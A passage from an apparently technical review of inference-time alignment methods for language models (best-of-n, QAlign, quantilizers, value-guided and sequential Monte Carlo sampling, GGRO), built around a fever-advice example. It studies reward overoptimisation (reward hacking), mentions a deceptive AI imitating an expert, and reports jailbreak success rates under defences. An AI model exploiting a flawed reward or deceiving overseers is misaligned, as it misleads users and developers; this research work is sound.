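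The broader test started from an 8-billion-weight version of the open model Tülu 3, trained on demonstrations but not on preferences. Each method drew 1,024 answers per question, and a general-purpose reward model scored them. The last row gives results for the same model after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning, on 271,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

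| Method | Average | Truthfulness | Following instructions | General knowledge | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.5% | 45.3% | 59.3% | 57.1% | 74.3% | 31.6% |
| Majority voting | 62.3% | 43.7% | 72.6% | 59.4% | 86.3% | 49.4% |
| Weighted voting | 59.2% | 46.1% | 49.5% | 62.2% | 85.2% | 53.0% |
| QAlign | 67.1% | 51.5% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 87.8% | 58.0% |
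| DPO model, majority voting | 65.6% | 45.4% | 76.2% | 62.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% |

Majority voting ignores the reward and returns the most common final answer. Weighted voting is a form of importance sampling, in which each independent sample gets a vote of size exp(r/β). QAlign also ends with a vote, among the answers it has passed through. (On the instruction-following test, where answers are free text, all the voting methods return the output whose wording overlaps most with the others.)

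QAlign's lead of nearly 14 points over best-of-n is flattering because best-of-n returns a single sample without voting. The lead also reflects errors in the reward model, which hurt best-of-n most. QAlign leads majority voting on the same model by 4.8 points. It leads the DPO model with voting by 1.5 points, but is slightly behind on three of the five tests. Still, QAlign performed about as well as preference training without changing the model's weights, and its largest gain over the DPO model was on truthfulness, the test closest to alignment.

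Neither experiment used a raw base model, so they show what sampling can add after some post-training. Nor did they measure harmlessness.

Each step rewrites half the answer on average, so QAlign generates about half as many tokens as drawing the same number of independent samples would. But the steps have to run one after another, so a user would wait a long time for 1,024 of them. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) applies the same algorithm block by block to models that also take images, partly to reduce this overhead.

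### Selecting block by block

Selecting among whole answers wastes many draws when quality depends on many separate parts. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, and each independently has a one-in-four chance of being good. A flawless answer then appears about once in a million draws, or ten million sentences. If the reward function can score each sentence as it is written, a sampler can redraw each bad sentence until it gets a good one, which takes about 40 sentences in all.

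Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, use this idea in a method called AdaSearch. For each block of tokens, it generates several candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its main version generates more candidates for early blocks, for example six for the first, then three, two and one. In a check on 50 prompts, the variance of the reward scores fell by more than 75% between the first block and the fourth. Selection can raise the score most where candidates differ most, and the opening of an answer often determines whether it will be a refusal or a set of instructions.

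The team compared AdaSearch with best-of-30 at equal computation, using eight models and 300 prompts for each main test. GPT-4.1 judged each method's outputs against plain sampling. AdaSearch had the higher win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons. On two tests of harmlessness, its win rate was higher by an average of 6.5 and 8.4 percentage points. Best-of-30 did better only with Pythia-6.9B on school mathematics, where it won 22% of the time and AdaSearch won 19%.

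At least four of the eight were base models, which makes these results more relevant than QAlign's to sampling without post-training. On harmful questions, AdaSearch's answers from the base model Llama-3.1-8B beat plain samples 89% of the time, compared with 75% for best-of-n. But a win means only that the judge preferred one answer to the other, so these rates don't measure how many answers were harmless.

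Choosing block by block also reduces accuracy, because it can't undo an early choice and needs a reward model that can score an unfinished answer. Quamar and colleagues used reward models meant for partial text and found that early scores correlated with the final ones, more strongly as the answer progressed.

### Moving the proposals

All these methods draw their candidates from the unmodified base model, whereas adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP) uses the reward to change the distribution it samples from. In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the pre-logits, the vectors that a model computes just before it scores the next token. They generate 32 answers with different noise, weight each by its reward, and center the next round's noise on the weighted average.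 After 32 rounds, the method returns the highest-reward answer from any round. With a single round and all the weight on the highest-reward answer, AISP reduces to best-of-n.

AISP achieved a higher average reward than best-of-1,024 with nucleus sampling in all 12 combinations of model, reward model and dataset. Its advantage was smaller when GPT-4 compared the answers. AISP won more often in nine combinations, tied in two and lost narrowly in one. In the best-known setting, Llama-3-8B on questions from Reddit, it won 51% of comparisons and lost 42%. AISP also requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't give.

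Shifting the noise lets AISP reach answers that the base model would almost never write, but the search has to start from ordinary samples. In the early rounds, the noise changed the model's top choice at only about 10% of tokens, and the search moves only if some of those nearby answers score better than others. QAlign and block-wise selection similarly depend on partial improvements. If the reward stays flat until an entire answer is right, these methods do little better than sampling until a right answer appears by chance.

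Except for AISP, these methods can only choose among outputs the base model generates, however good the reward is. Four draws include a good answer for the parent 59% of the time, and sixteen do 97% of the time. If the base model had never learned the sound advice in C and D, best-of-n would still avoid the dangerous dose, but it could return nothing better than the unhelpful answer, however large n was.

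## What happens when the reward model is wrong?

So far, the rewards in the fever example have been correct. Suppose the base model can also give a fifth answer, which praises the parent's instincts and falsely says that no fever ever needs a doctor. The model writes it once in a thousand attempts, so the other four answers each lose a thousandth of their probability. The fifth answer's true reward is −1, but the reward model gives it 5, more than it gives any honest answer, because the people who rated answers liked the praise.

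Best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n draws, picks the falsehood whenever it comes up at all. That has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| n | Chance of the falsehood | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| 256 | 23% | 2.68 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.90 | 0.10 |

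The average true reward peaks at n = 56, and beyond about 1,150 draws the parent would do better with plain sampling. The reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think the outputs were still improving. This is overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, in which raising a reward model's score lowers the true quality.

A more exact sampler doesn't help. The target distribution, which multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β), gives the falsehood a probability of 10% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 0.5. The average true reward is 0.58 in the first case and −0.59 in the second. Best-of-n does better here because it isn't affected by the size of the mistaken score.

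QAlign approaches this fixed target as it takes more steps, even if the target is bad. At β = 0.5, its chance of giving the falsehood would rise from 0.1% to 83%, so extra steps would hurt the parent. Faria reports that QAlign's accuracy kept improving with more computation, while best-of-n's declined. Those results are good evidence about the reward models and settings tested, but they don't show that the method is safe with others.

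### Measuring the decline

Plotting true reward against optimisation requires a way to measure true reward, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion weights, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

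With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d × (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that value of d, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 4 nats, or n of about 150, the gains would be gone at 16 nats, or n of about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted data up to n = 60,000.

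Reinforcement learning took much more divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold reward, and also to lower it again. When the team plotted gold reward against the proxy's score instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. The same number of nats therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Larger proxies and more data raised the gold reward, but proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

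Random error alone wouldn't cause such a decline. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and both follow bell curves, a rise in the proxy's score is part true quality and part error, in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, true quality rises half as much as the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues concluded that a falling gold reward requires a different kind of error, as in the fever example, where the largest error is on a rare answer.

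These results are from 2022 and come from GPT-3 models that had already been trained on demonstrations. The gold model is itself only a substitute for human judgment. Later work has mostly kept the same experimental design.

### What more feedback buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent reward from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, no method can improve the average reward by more than

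σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The best of m draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so the most we can learn from the feedback is which of those is best. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this bound by only 37%.

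The useful divergence is therefore about log(pM). Since the divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, a developer with ten times as much relevant feedback can usefully take roughly ten times as many draws. However, the developer would need an estimate of p to use this as a rule, and the ceiling doesn't explain why quality falls beyond it. Aouad and colleagues show that the ceiling is nearly reachable using a construction in which the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the average true reward, but real reward models evidently fall short of this standard.

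To test the rule, the team used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew in line with √(log M), which accounted for 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Log M fit that proxy almost as well, but √(log M) fit the larger ones better. Under either formula, the returns to feedback diminish quickly. The pattern was the same when the team reweighted the responses exponentially, and it also held, though less tightly, when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

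### Coverage and pessimism

A reward model can have a small average error and still mislead a sampler. In the fever example, it is off by 6 points on one answer in a thousand, so its mean squared error on the base model's answers is 0.036. The square root is 0.19, which looks small on a scale from −1 to 2.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much damage this kind of error can do. Their coverage coefficient, C, is the ratio of an ideal sampler's probabilities to the base model's, averaged over the ideal sampler's outputs. It is low when the base model often writes what the ideal sampler would return. For a sampler that always gave the excellent answer, C is about 1/0.05, or 20. They prove that every method, however much computation it uses, can fall short of the ideal on some problem by at least ¼√(Cε²), where ε² is the mean squared error.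 With C = 20 and ε² = 0.036, that is 0.21 points of reward.

For best-of-n, the guarantee bounds the shortfall by the sum of two terms. One, proportional to C/n, shrinks as n grows because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other, proportional to √(nε²), grows because more draws are also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates. With the best choice of n, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lower limit for all methods is proportional to ε. Cutting the typical error by a factor of eight therefore improves the guarantee only fourfold, and Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n can do better in general. Best-of-n nearly matches the limit under a stricter form of coverage, which requires the largest ratio to be small as well as the average.

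Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, changes the target. It replaces the exponential with a straight line:

base probability × max(0, (r − λ)/β)

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one, and outputs that score below λ get zero probability. This distribution maximises the average score minus β times a chi-squared penalty, which squares the relative change in each output's probability. The penalty becomes very large when a sampler shifts a lot of probability onto outputs that the base model rarely produces, where there is little evidence about the reward model's accuracy. The "pessimism" in the name refers to discounting high scores on these outputs.

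On the five fever answers, the two targets come out as follows. The settings of β are not equivalent, since the penalties differ.

| β | Falsehood, exponential | True reward, exponential | Falsehood, linear | True reward, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.6% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 83% | −0.59 | 1.1% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 100% | −1.00 | 4.2% | 1.53 |

At β = 0.5 the linear target also gives the dangerous dose zero probability. But a small enough β still gives the falsehood nearly all the probability, and the linear target's best results here are no better than those of best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Its advantage is that β controls how cautious it is, while n affects only the amount of computation. For a fixed β, Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average true reward that holds for every sufficiently large n.

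Rejection sampling also takes fewer draws for the linear target. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, it takes on the order of ten draws, compared with as many as 22,000 for the exponential target.

The experiments support the theory only moderately. Huang and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini, a post-trained model, to test both methods on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and the mathematics and chemistry questions from a general-knowledge test, with four reward models for each. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% compared with plain sampling, while the pessimistic sampler raised it by 0.9%. The pessimistic sampler had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were within the noise. The comparison also favours it, because the team chose the best β for each case but did not tune n. They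 suspect that its advantage doesn't show on right-or-wrong questions, where the stricter form of coverage is no harder to satisfy than the ordinary one.

### Stopping at the peak

A developer who can measure true reward on a sample of outputs could keep best-of-n and look for the right n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer an algorithm for this, HedgeTune. It converts each proxy score into a percentile u, estimates the true reward r(u) at each percentile, and solves for the n at which another draw would neither help nor hurt:

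∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The integral runs from 0 to 1. Best-of-n picks percentile u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, and the left-hand side is the derivative of the average true reward with respect to n. The same approach can set the temperature in soft best-of-n, which picks a draw at random, with higher-scoring draws more likely to be picked.

Khalaf and colleagues justify the search with a theorem that the average true reward, as a function of n, either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that the top 0.1% of outputs by proxy score are good, the rest of the top 3% are bad, the rest of the top 63% are good, and all others are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good output 60% of the time at n = 1, 87% at n = 3, 14% at n = 100 and 95% at n = 3,000, so the average turns twice. The claim holds if true quality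 rises and then falls with the proxy score, which is a reasonable guess about many reward models. Even then, the theorem allows for an average that never falls, so the "inevitability" in its name is conditional.

One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong about only the top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Other experiments used small proxies trained on a larger reward model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning the temperature recovered the peak true reward in cases where the true reward rose and then fell. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

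A developer with true scores could use them to improve the reward model instead, but choosing a single number takes far fewer. A slow expert judge might be practical for one round of calibration but not for every answer. A harder problem is that the peak is an average over prompts, and the parent sends only one. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins for a particular prompt.

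### Errors with heavy tails

The usual defence against a bad reward model is to stay close to the base model in KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that whether this works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

Suppose the reward model overrates a base model output by more than t with probability 1/t³. A sampler could produce outputs overrated by about t with probability 10/t, and otherwise copy the base model. Its average score would rise by about 10, whatever t is, even if its outputs were no better than before. Its KL divergence from the base model would be about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and only 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000, because it would produce overrated outputs so rarely. A KL penalty would therefore do little to prevent this. If large errors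 had probability e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain would require about 10 nats at either value of t.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some samplers can reach any average score with almost no divergence from the base model, while true quality stays at about the base model's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence raises true quality without limit.

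A related result applies to samplers that accept only outputs scoring above a threshold. When errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has the lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted outputs back to that of the base model, because a very high score is nearly always due to a large error. If the errors have light enough tails, average quality keeps rising. The exponential target doesn't exist as a distribution for heavy-tailed scores, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β.

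Real texts have a maximum length, so a reward model's errors can't be unlimited, but they could still look heavy-tailed over the range that a sampler can reach. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 outputs from a chat model scores that were close to a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A sampler that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward for about 13 nats of divergence. These results are reassuring about those models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also concede that training may not find the samplers in their proof, and that error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

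### Limiting how much any output can gain

KL divergence is an average, so a sampler can keep it small and still make a very rare output vastly more common. At t = 1,000, the sampler above makes the overrated outputs ten million times as likely. One alternative is to cap that multiplier.

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a sampler that does this. The concern was that an agent's goals might leave out something its operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that makes money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

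A quantilizer ranks the base distribution's outputs by score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. (If tied outputs straddle the cut-off, the formula in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.) With q = 0.1, the parent gets the excellent answer 50% of the time, the good one 49% and the falsehood 1%.

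Each output's probability is at most Q(y)/q, where Q(y) is its base probability. For any cost c(y) that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base model

The bound holds whatever the reward model's errors are, and nobody has to know which outputs are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this kind of sampling to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The apple picked is very likely safe, whereas an optimiser that searched hard enough might end up choosing only among bad apples.

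Best-of-n has the same bound with n in place of 1/q. It returns one of its n draws, so the cost of that answer can't exceed the total cost of all n, which is on average n times the cost of one sample from the base model. The exponential target has no such protection against large errors. At β = 0.5, it makes the falsehood over 800 times as likely as the base model does, and a higher mistaken score would raise that factor further.

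For the same bound, the quantilizer makes better use of the scores than best-of-10. In the fever example, its average true reward with q = 0.1 is 1.48, compared with 1.27 for best-of-10. It needs more draws to find the cut-off. A developer could approximate it by drawing 1,000 answers and returning one at random from the 100 highest-scoring.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, argues that we don't know how to specify a distribution that we could sample many times without getting a bad output. The natural substitute is a language model prompted to write as a good person would, but it may instead write as someone who merely thinks they are good. As q shrinks, the sampler also selects text from more capable and less typical authors, possibly including a deceptive AI imitating a human expert. On this view, quantilizing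 adds little to the underlying model, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

One commenter on the essay replies that this misses the purpose of quantilizers, which are meant to be safer than unrestricted optimisers when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter worries more about the base distribution being unsafe to begin with. Another commenter points out that the guarantee needs a limit on the hidden cost, the amount by which an output's score exceeds its true value. Without that limit, the base model's expected cost may be infinite, which would make the bound useless.

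For an ordinary base model, the dangerous dose is the more immediate problem. Its base probability is about 0.30, so at q = 0.25 the upper bound on its probability is 1.2, which rules out nothing. The quantilizer eliminates it only because the reward model ranks it last. The bound protects against harms that the base model rarely produces, but preventing common ones requires an accurate reward or a better prompt. Even rare harms add up over many uses.

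*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of restraint, arguing that optimising less hard restricts an agent's planning across the board and so sacrifices too much performance for the safety it adds. How much performance is lost depends on how rare good outputs are. The base model writes the excellent fever answer one time in twenty, so a few dozen draws capture nearly all the available benefit while making any rare harm at most a few dozen times as likely. If a task needs an output that the base model writes once in a million attempts, any sampler that finds it reliably has to be able to make an output nearly a million times as likely, and a harm with a base probability of one in a million could then become almost certain.

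## Can generation be steered token by token?

A sampler that selects among finished answers needs at least one draft that is good throughout. If we knew at each token which continuations lead to high reward, we could steer the answer as it is written. An exact rule for this exists, but it depends on a quantity that nobody can compute for real text.

### The exact rule

Write s for an unfinished output and Q(s) for the probability that the base model's output begins with it, leaving out the prompt. Under the target distribution, the probability of beginning with s is the total probability of all outputs y that begin that way:

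Q\*(s) = Σ Q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each Q(y) is Q(s) times the probability of the rest of y given s. Taking Q(s) outside the sum leaves the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of s. The value function V expresses this average on the same scale as the reward:

V(s) = β × log(average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's completions of s)

This gives Q\*(s) = Q(s) × exp(V(s)/β) / Z. To get the target's probability for the next token t, divide the probability of beginning with s and then t by the probability of beginning with s:

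Q\*(t | s) = Q(t | s) × exp(V(s t)/β) / exp(V(s)/β)

The denominator is the same for every t. The sampler therefore multiplies each of the base model's next-token probabilities by exp(V/β), where V is the value of the text with that token added, and rescales the results to sum to one. Sampling every token this way gives an exact sample from the target distribution.

For a finished output, V is the reward. For an empty output, it is β log Z, the highest score any model can reach on the penalised reinforcement learning objective. V is close to the average reward of the completions when β is large and to the best reward among them when β is small.

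In the fever example, suppose the unhelpful answer begins with "It" and the other three begin with "Give". Those three then differ in the dose, and the good answer stops where the excellent one goes on to explain when to call a doctor. With β = 1, the steps are as follows.

| Step | Base probability of the step | exp(V) | V | Target probability of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" (leads to A) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.36 |
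| "Give" (leads to B, C or D) | 0.50 | 1.78 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| After "Give", the dangerous dose (B) | 0.60 | 0.37 | −1 | 0.12 |
| After "Give", the right dose (C or D) | 0.40 | 3.89 | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| After the right dose, stop (C) | 0.75 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.52 |
| After the right dose, mention the doctor (D) | 0.25 | 7.39 | 2 | 0.48 |

Multiplying along the path to D gives 0.64 × 0.88 × 0.48 = 0.27, its probability under the target.

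The average reward is −0.10 after "Give" and 0 after "It", because the dangerous dose is the most likely continuation of "Give". The exact rule still favours "Give", since later steps will mostly steer away from that dose. A sampler that used average rewards in place of V would choose "It" 52% of the time, and its answers would have an average reward of 0.54 instead of 0.75.

With exact values, rare outputs take little computation to reach. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the computation needed depends on the largest ratio of target to base probability at any single step, multiplied by the number of steps. The 50-sentence answer that took about 10¹⁵ draws with rejection sampling would need about two draws per sentence, or a hundred sentences in all.

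### Estimating the value of unfinished text

Computing V exactly requires averaging over every possible completion. A sampler could estimate it by drawing a few completions, but drawing ten for each of 50 candidate tokens at each of 200 positions takes 100,000 completions for one answer.

An ordinary reward model can give misleading scores to unfinished text. A model fitted to whole answers has had little training on fragments, so its scores for them may be arbitrary. Even a reward model that scored every string correctly as a finished answer would not measure how good the answer is likely to be once completed. "Some parents give aspirin" is a bad answer to the fever question if it stops there, though it may usually continue with a warning that aspirin is dangerous for children. Conversely, a warm, confident opening can score well whatever follows.

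Early methods used small classifiers instead of reward models. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM, 2019) attached a topic or sentiment classifier to the model's internal activations. Before generating each token, PPLM shifted those activations in the direction that raised the classifier's score, which took several extra passes through the model.

In 2021, Kevin Yang and Dan Klein's FUDGE replaced this adjustment with multiplication. They trained a classifier to predict, from the text so far, whether the finished text would have a desired property, and multiplied each next-token probability by that prediction. This is the exact rule for a yes-or-no reward if the classifier is right. The fever example also fits this form if we use the imaginary judge, who approves each answer with some probability. The judge would approve 24% of the base model's completions after "Give" and 14% after "It",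 the same ratio as 1.78 to 1.00 in the table.

ARGS, a 2024 method from Khanov and colleagues, appends each of the most probable next tokens to the text, scores the results with an ordinary reward model, and adds a multiple of each score to the token's log-probability. Its greedy version picks the token with the highest total. Lin and Zhang (2026) used that version as a baseline for their own method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ARGS reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 54.0% to 43.1%, but best-of-64 reduced it to 34.3%. On a hard general-knowledge test, ARGS took longer than best-of-64 and lowered the accuracy of a smaller model from 39.5% to 37.3%.

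Controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues at Google proposed in 2024, trains a separate scorer for unfinished text. They sample many complete answers from the base model, record the rewards, and train the scorer to predict the final reward from each partial answer. The scorer can adjust individual tokens or select among candidate blocks of text. Because it predicts the average reward, it makes the mistake with "Give" described above, although the gap between that average and V closes as β grows.

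Fitting a scorer to exp(r/β) instead would give V in principle, since a least-squares fit predicts the average. But when β is small, rare high-reward completions dominate that average. At β = 0.1, exp(r/β) is about 485 million for the excellent answer and 22,000 for the good one. Ten sampled completions after "Give" would miss the excellent answer 35% of the time, and the estimated average would then be thousands of times too low.

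Other researchers have designed reward models specifically for token-by-token generation. Rashid and colleagues trained one on comparisons between unfinished texts, and GenARM computes the reward from the next-token probabilities of a small language model. GenARM is faster than ARGS because it scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass, while ARGS has to score each candidate separately.

### Many partial outputs at once

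A sampler that follows an estimated value function can't correct an early mistake. Sequential Monte Carlo, an older statistical method for sampling step by step, handles this by developing many partial outputs together and reallocating them as better information arrives. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, adapted it to language models. A "twist", written ψ, is a learned estimate of exp(V/β). The algorithm works as follows:

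1. Start K copies of the empty output.
2. Extend each copy s by one token t, drawn from some proposal distribution q.
3. Give each copy the weight

[Q(t | s) / q(t | s)] × ψ(s t) / ψ(s)

4. Draw K copies from the current ones with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Copies with low weights tend to disappear, and those with high weights multiply.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. At the last token, use the actual exp(r/β) in place of ψ(s t), and pick one finished output in proportion to its weight.

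The proposal can be the base model, in which case the weight is the ratio of the new twist to the previous one. It can also be the token rule with ψ in place of exp(V/β), which wastes fewer copies. With this second proposal and perfect twists, every weight equals one, so resampling is unnecessary.

When the twists are imperfect, the weights restore information that the token rule loses by rescaling. Suppose ψ gives both openings of the fever answer a value of 1 at the first word but is accurate from then on. The token rule starts half the answers with "It" and cannot correct this later, so the parent gets the unhelpful answer half the time. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo with 1,000 copies also starts with about 500 of each. At the next step, the "Give" copies have a weight of 1.78 and the "It" copies a weight of 1, so resampling leaves about 640 "Give" copies and 360 "It" copies, as the target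 requires.

Because the last step uses the actual reward, the output distribution approaches the target as K grows, even if the twists are poor. But poor twists increase the K required, and resampling can discard the best candidates before there is evidence in their favour. It also reduces variety, as it did in the parallel version of power sampling.

Zhao and colleagues report that the method works for writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, filling gaps in text, and drawing undesirable outputs from a pretrained model, which developers can use to find and train away harmful behaviour. The algorithm is as good at finding harmful text as helpful text, depending on the reward. They also derive upper and lower bounds on log Z. The gap between these bounds limits how far a sampler's distribution can be from its target, so developers can measure inference errors separately from errors in the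 reward.

### How errors grow and how backtracking helps

Small errors in a value function can add up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* demonstrates this with strings of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely under the base model. The reward allows only strings without a c, so the target chooses a and b equally often. Suppose the estimate of exp(V/β) is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is an a. With ε = 0.1, the token rule picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This bias is barely noticeable in a short string, but over 10,000 letters it adds about 240 a's, nearly five times the standard deviation under the target. The sampler still produces only acceptable strings, but their distribution hardly overlaps with the target.

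Late estimates are worse. In a second example, the value function reacts to each token one step after it appears. Every candidate for the next token gets the same score, so the token rule reproduces the base model exactly, even though the estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two. A real value model could easily behave this way. Its estimate might not reflect the danger of a dose of "500" until the next word, "milligrams" or "micrograms", has been added, and by then the number is already in the text.

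The paper's remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step it stays where it is half the time, a technical device that guarantees convergence. Otherwise it chooses among these moves:

- add a token t, with weight Q(t | s) × the estimate of exp(V/β) for s followed by t
- delete the last token, with weight equal to the estimate for s itself

With exact values, the weights for adding each possible next token sum to the weight for deleting the last one, so the walk is equally likely to add or delete a token. If the estimate for the current text is twice the true value and the estimates for its extensions are correct, the walk deletes the last token two times out of three. An estimate made late in generation is useful because the sampler can still delete earlier tokens in response.

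The paper proves that VGB gets as close to the target as desired, without errors building up over the text, if the estimates are never off by more than a fixed factor and the sampler can check the actual reward of finished outputs. VGB is slower than ordinary generation, because its number of steps grows roughly with the square of the output's length rather than in proportion to it. A run may also end on an unfinished text, and repeating runs until one finishes can make the number of steps grow with the cube of the length, though a modified version brings this back to the square. When the estimates are accurate only on average, which is more realistic, the guarantee is weaker and the number of steps grows with the fifth power of the length.

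The experiments used tasks such as balancing brackets and writing test cases for a Python function. On the Python task, with a base model of half a billion weights, VGB matched the correct distribution of test-case lengths better than the token rule (an error of 70 versus 92), but did no better on the types of test case. The implementation also stopped the walk at the first finished output, which the theory does not cover. These results support the account of how errors accumulate, but they are not evidence about helpfulness or harm.

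### Following the reward model's gradient

Resampling and backtracking still choose among continuations that the base model proposes. Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO, takes some tokens from the reward model instead. It generates normally until the model's next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning that many tokens are plausible. It then computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens, inserts the token that the gradient favours most, and resumes generating with the base model until the next uncertain position. It repeats this a few times for each stretch of text and keeps the version with the highest reward.

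GGRO reduced the success rate of attacks that start the model's response with the first words of a compliant answer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time without a defence, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. Selecting stretches of text by reward without using the gradient gave a rate of 38.0%, so the gradient contributed a good part of the improvement. On a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model, GGRO reduced the rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

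The gradient measures how the reward would respond to a very small change, but replacing a token is a large change. Lin and Zhang found that drawing tokens at random in proportion to the gradient scores made the text incoherent, so they used only the top-scoring token. With this method, the model refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 6.0% for the undefended model and 0.4% for best-of-64. The method took less than a third as long as best-of-64 on the general-knowledge test, but 26% longer on short conversational answers.

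GGRO's accuracy kept rising with more computation, while best-of-n began to suffer from overoptimisation. But the comparison stopped at eight attempts per stretch, so it doesn't show that GGRO is immune to overoptimisation. Every model in these tests had also been post-trained, so it remains unclear how well the gradient would steer a base model.

### Adding what a small model learned

Instead of scoring text with a reward model, a sampler can take its guidance from a second language model. The usual formula uses a small model before and after tuning, and adds the change to a large base model's scores:

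score(t) = log Q_large(t | s) + log M_tuned(t | s) − log M_untuned(t | s)

Converting the scores back into probabilities is the same as multiplying the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's.

For example, suppose a user asks for help with a crime. The large base model begins with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 2% of the time. Tuning a small model lowered its probability of "Sure" from 50% to 10% and raised its probability of "Sorry" from 1% to 50%, so the ratios are 0.2 and 50. After its probabilities are multiplied by the small model's ratios and rescaled to sum to 1, the large model begins with "Sure" about 8% of the time and "Sorry" about 70% of the time. Where tuning made no difference, as with the capital of France, the ratios are 1 and the large model's probabilities stay the same.

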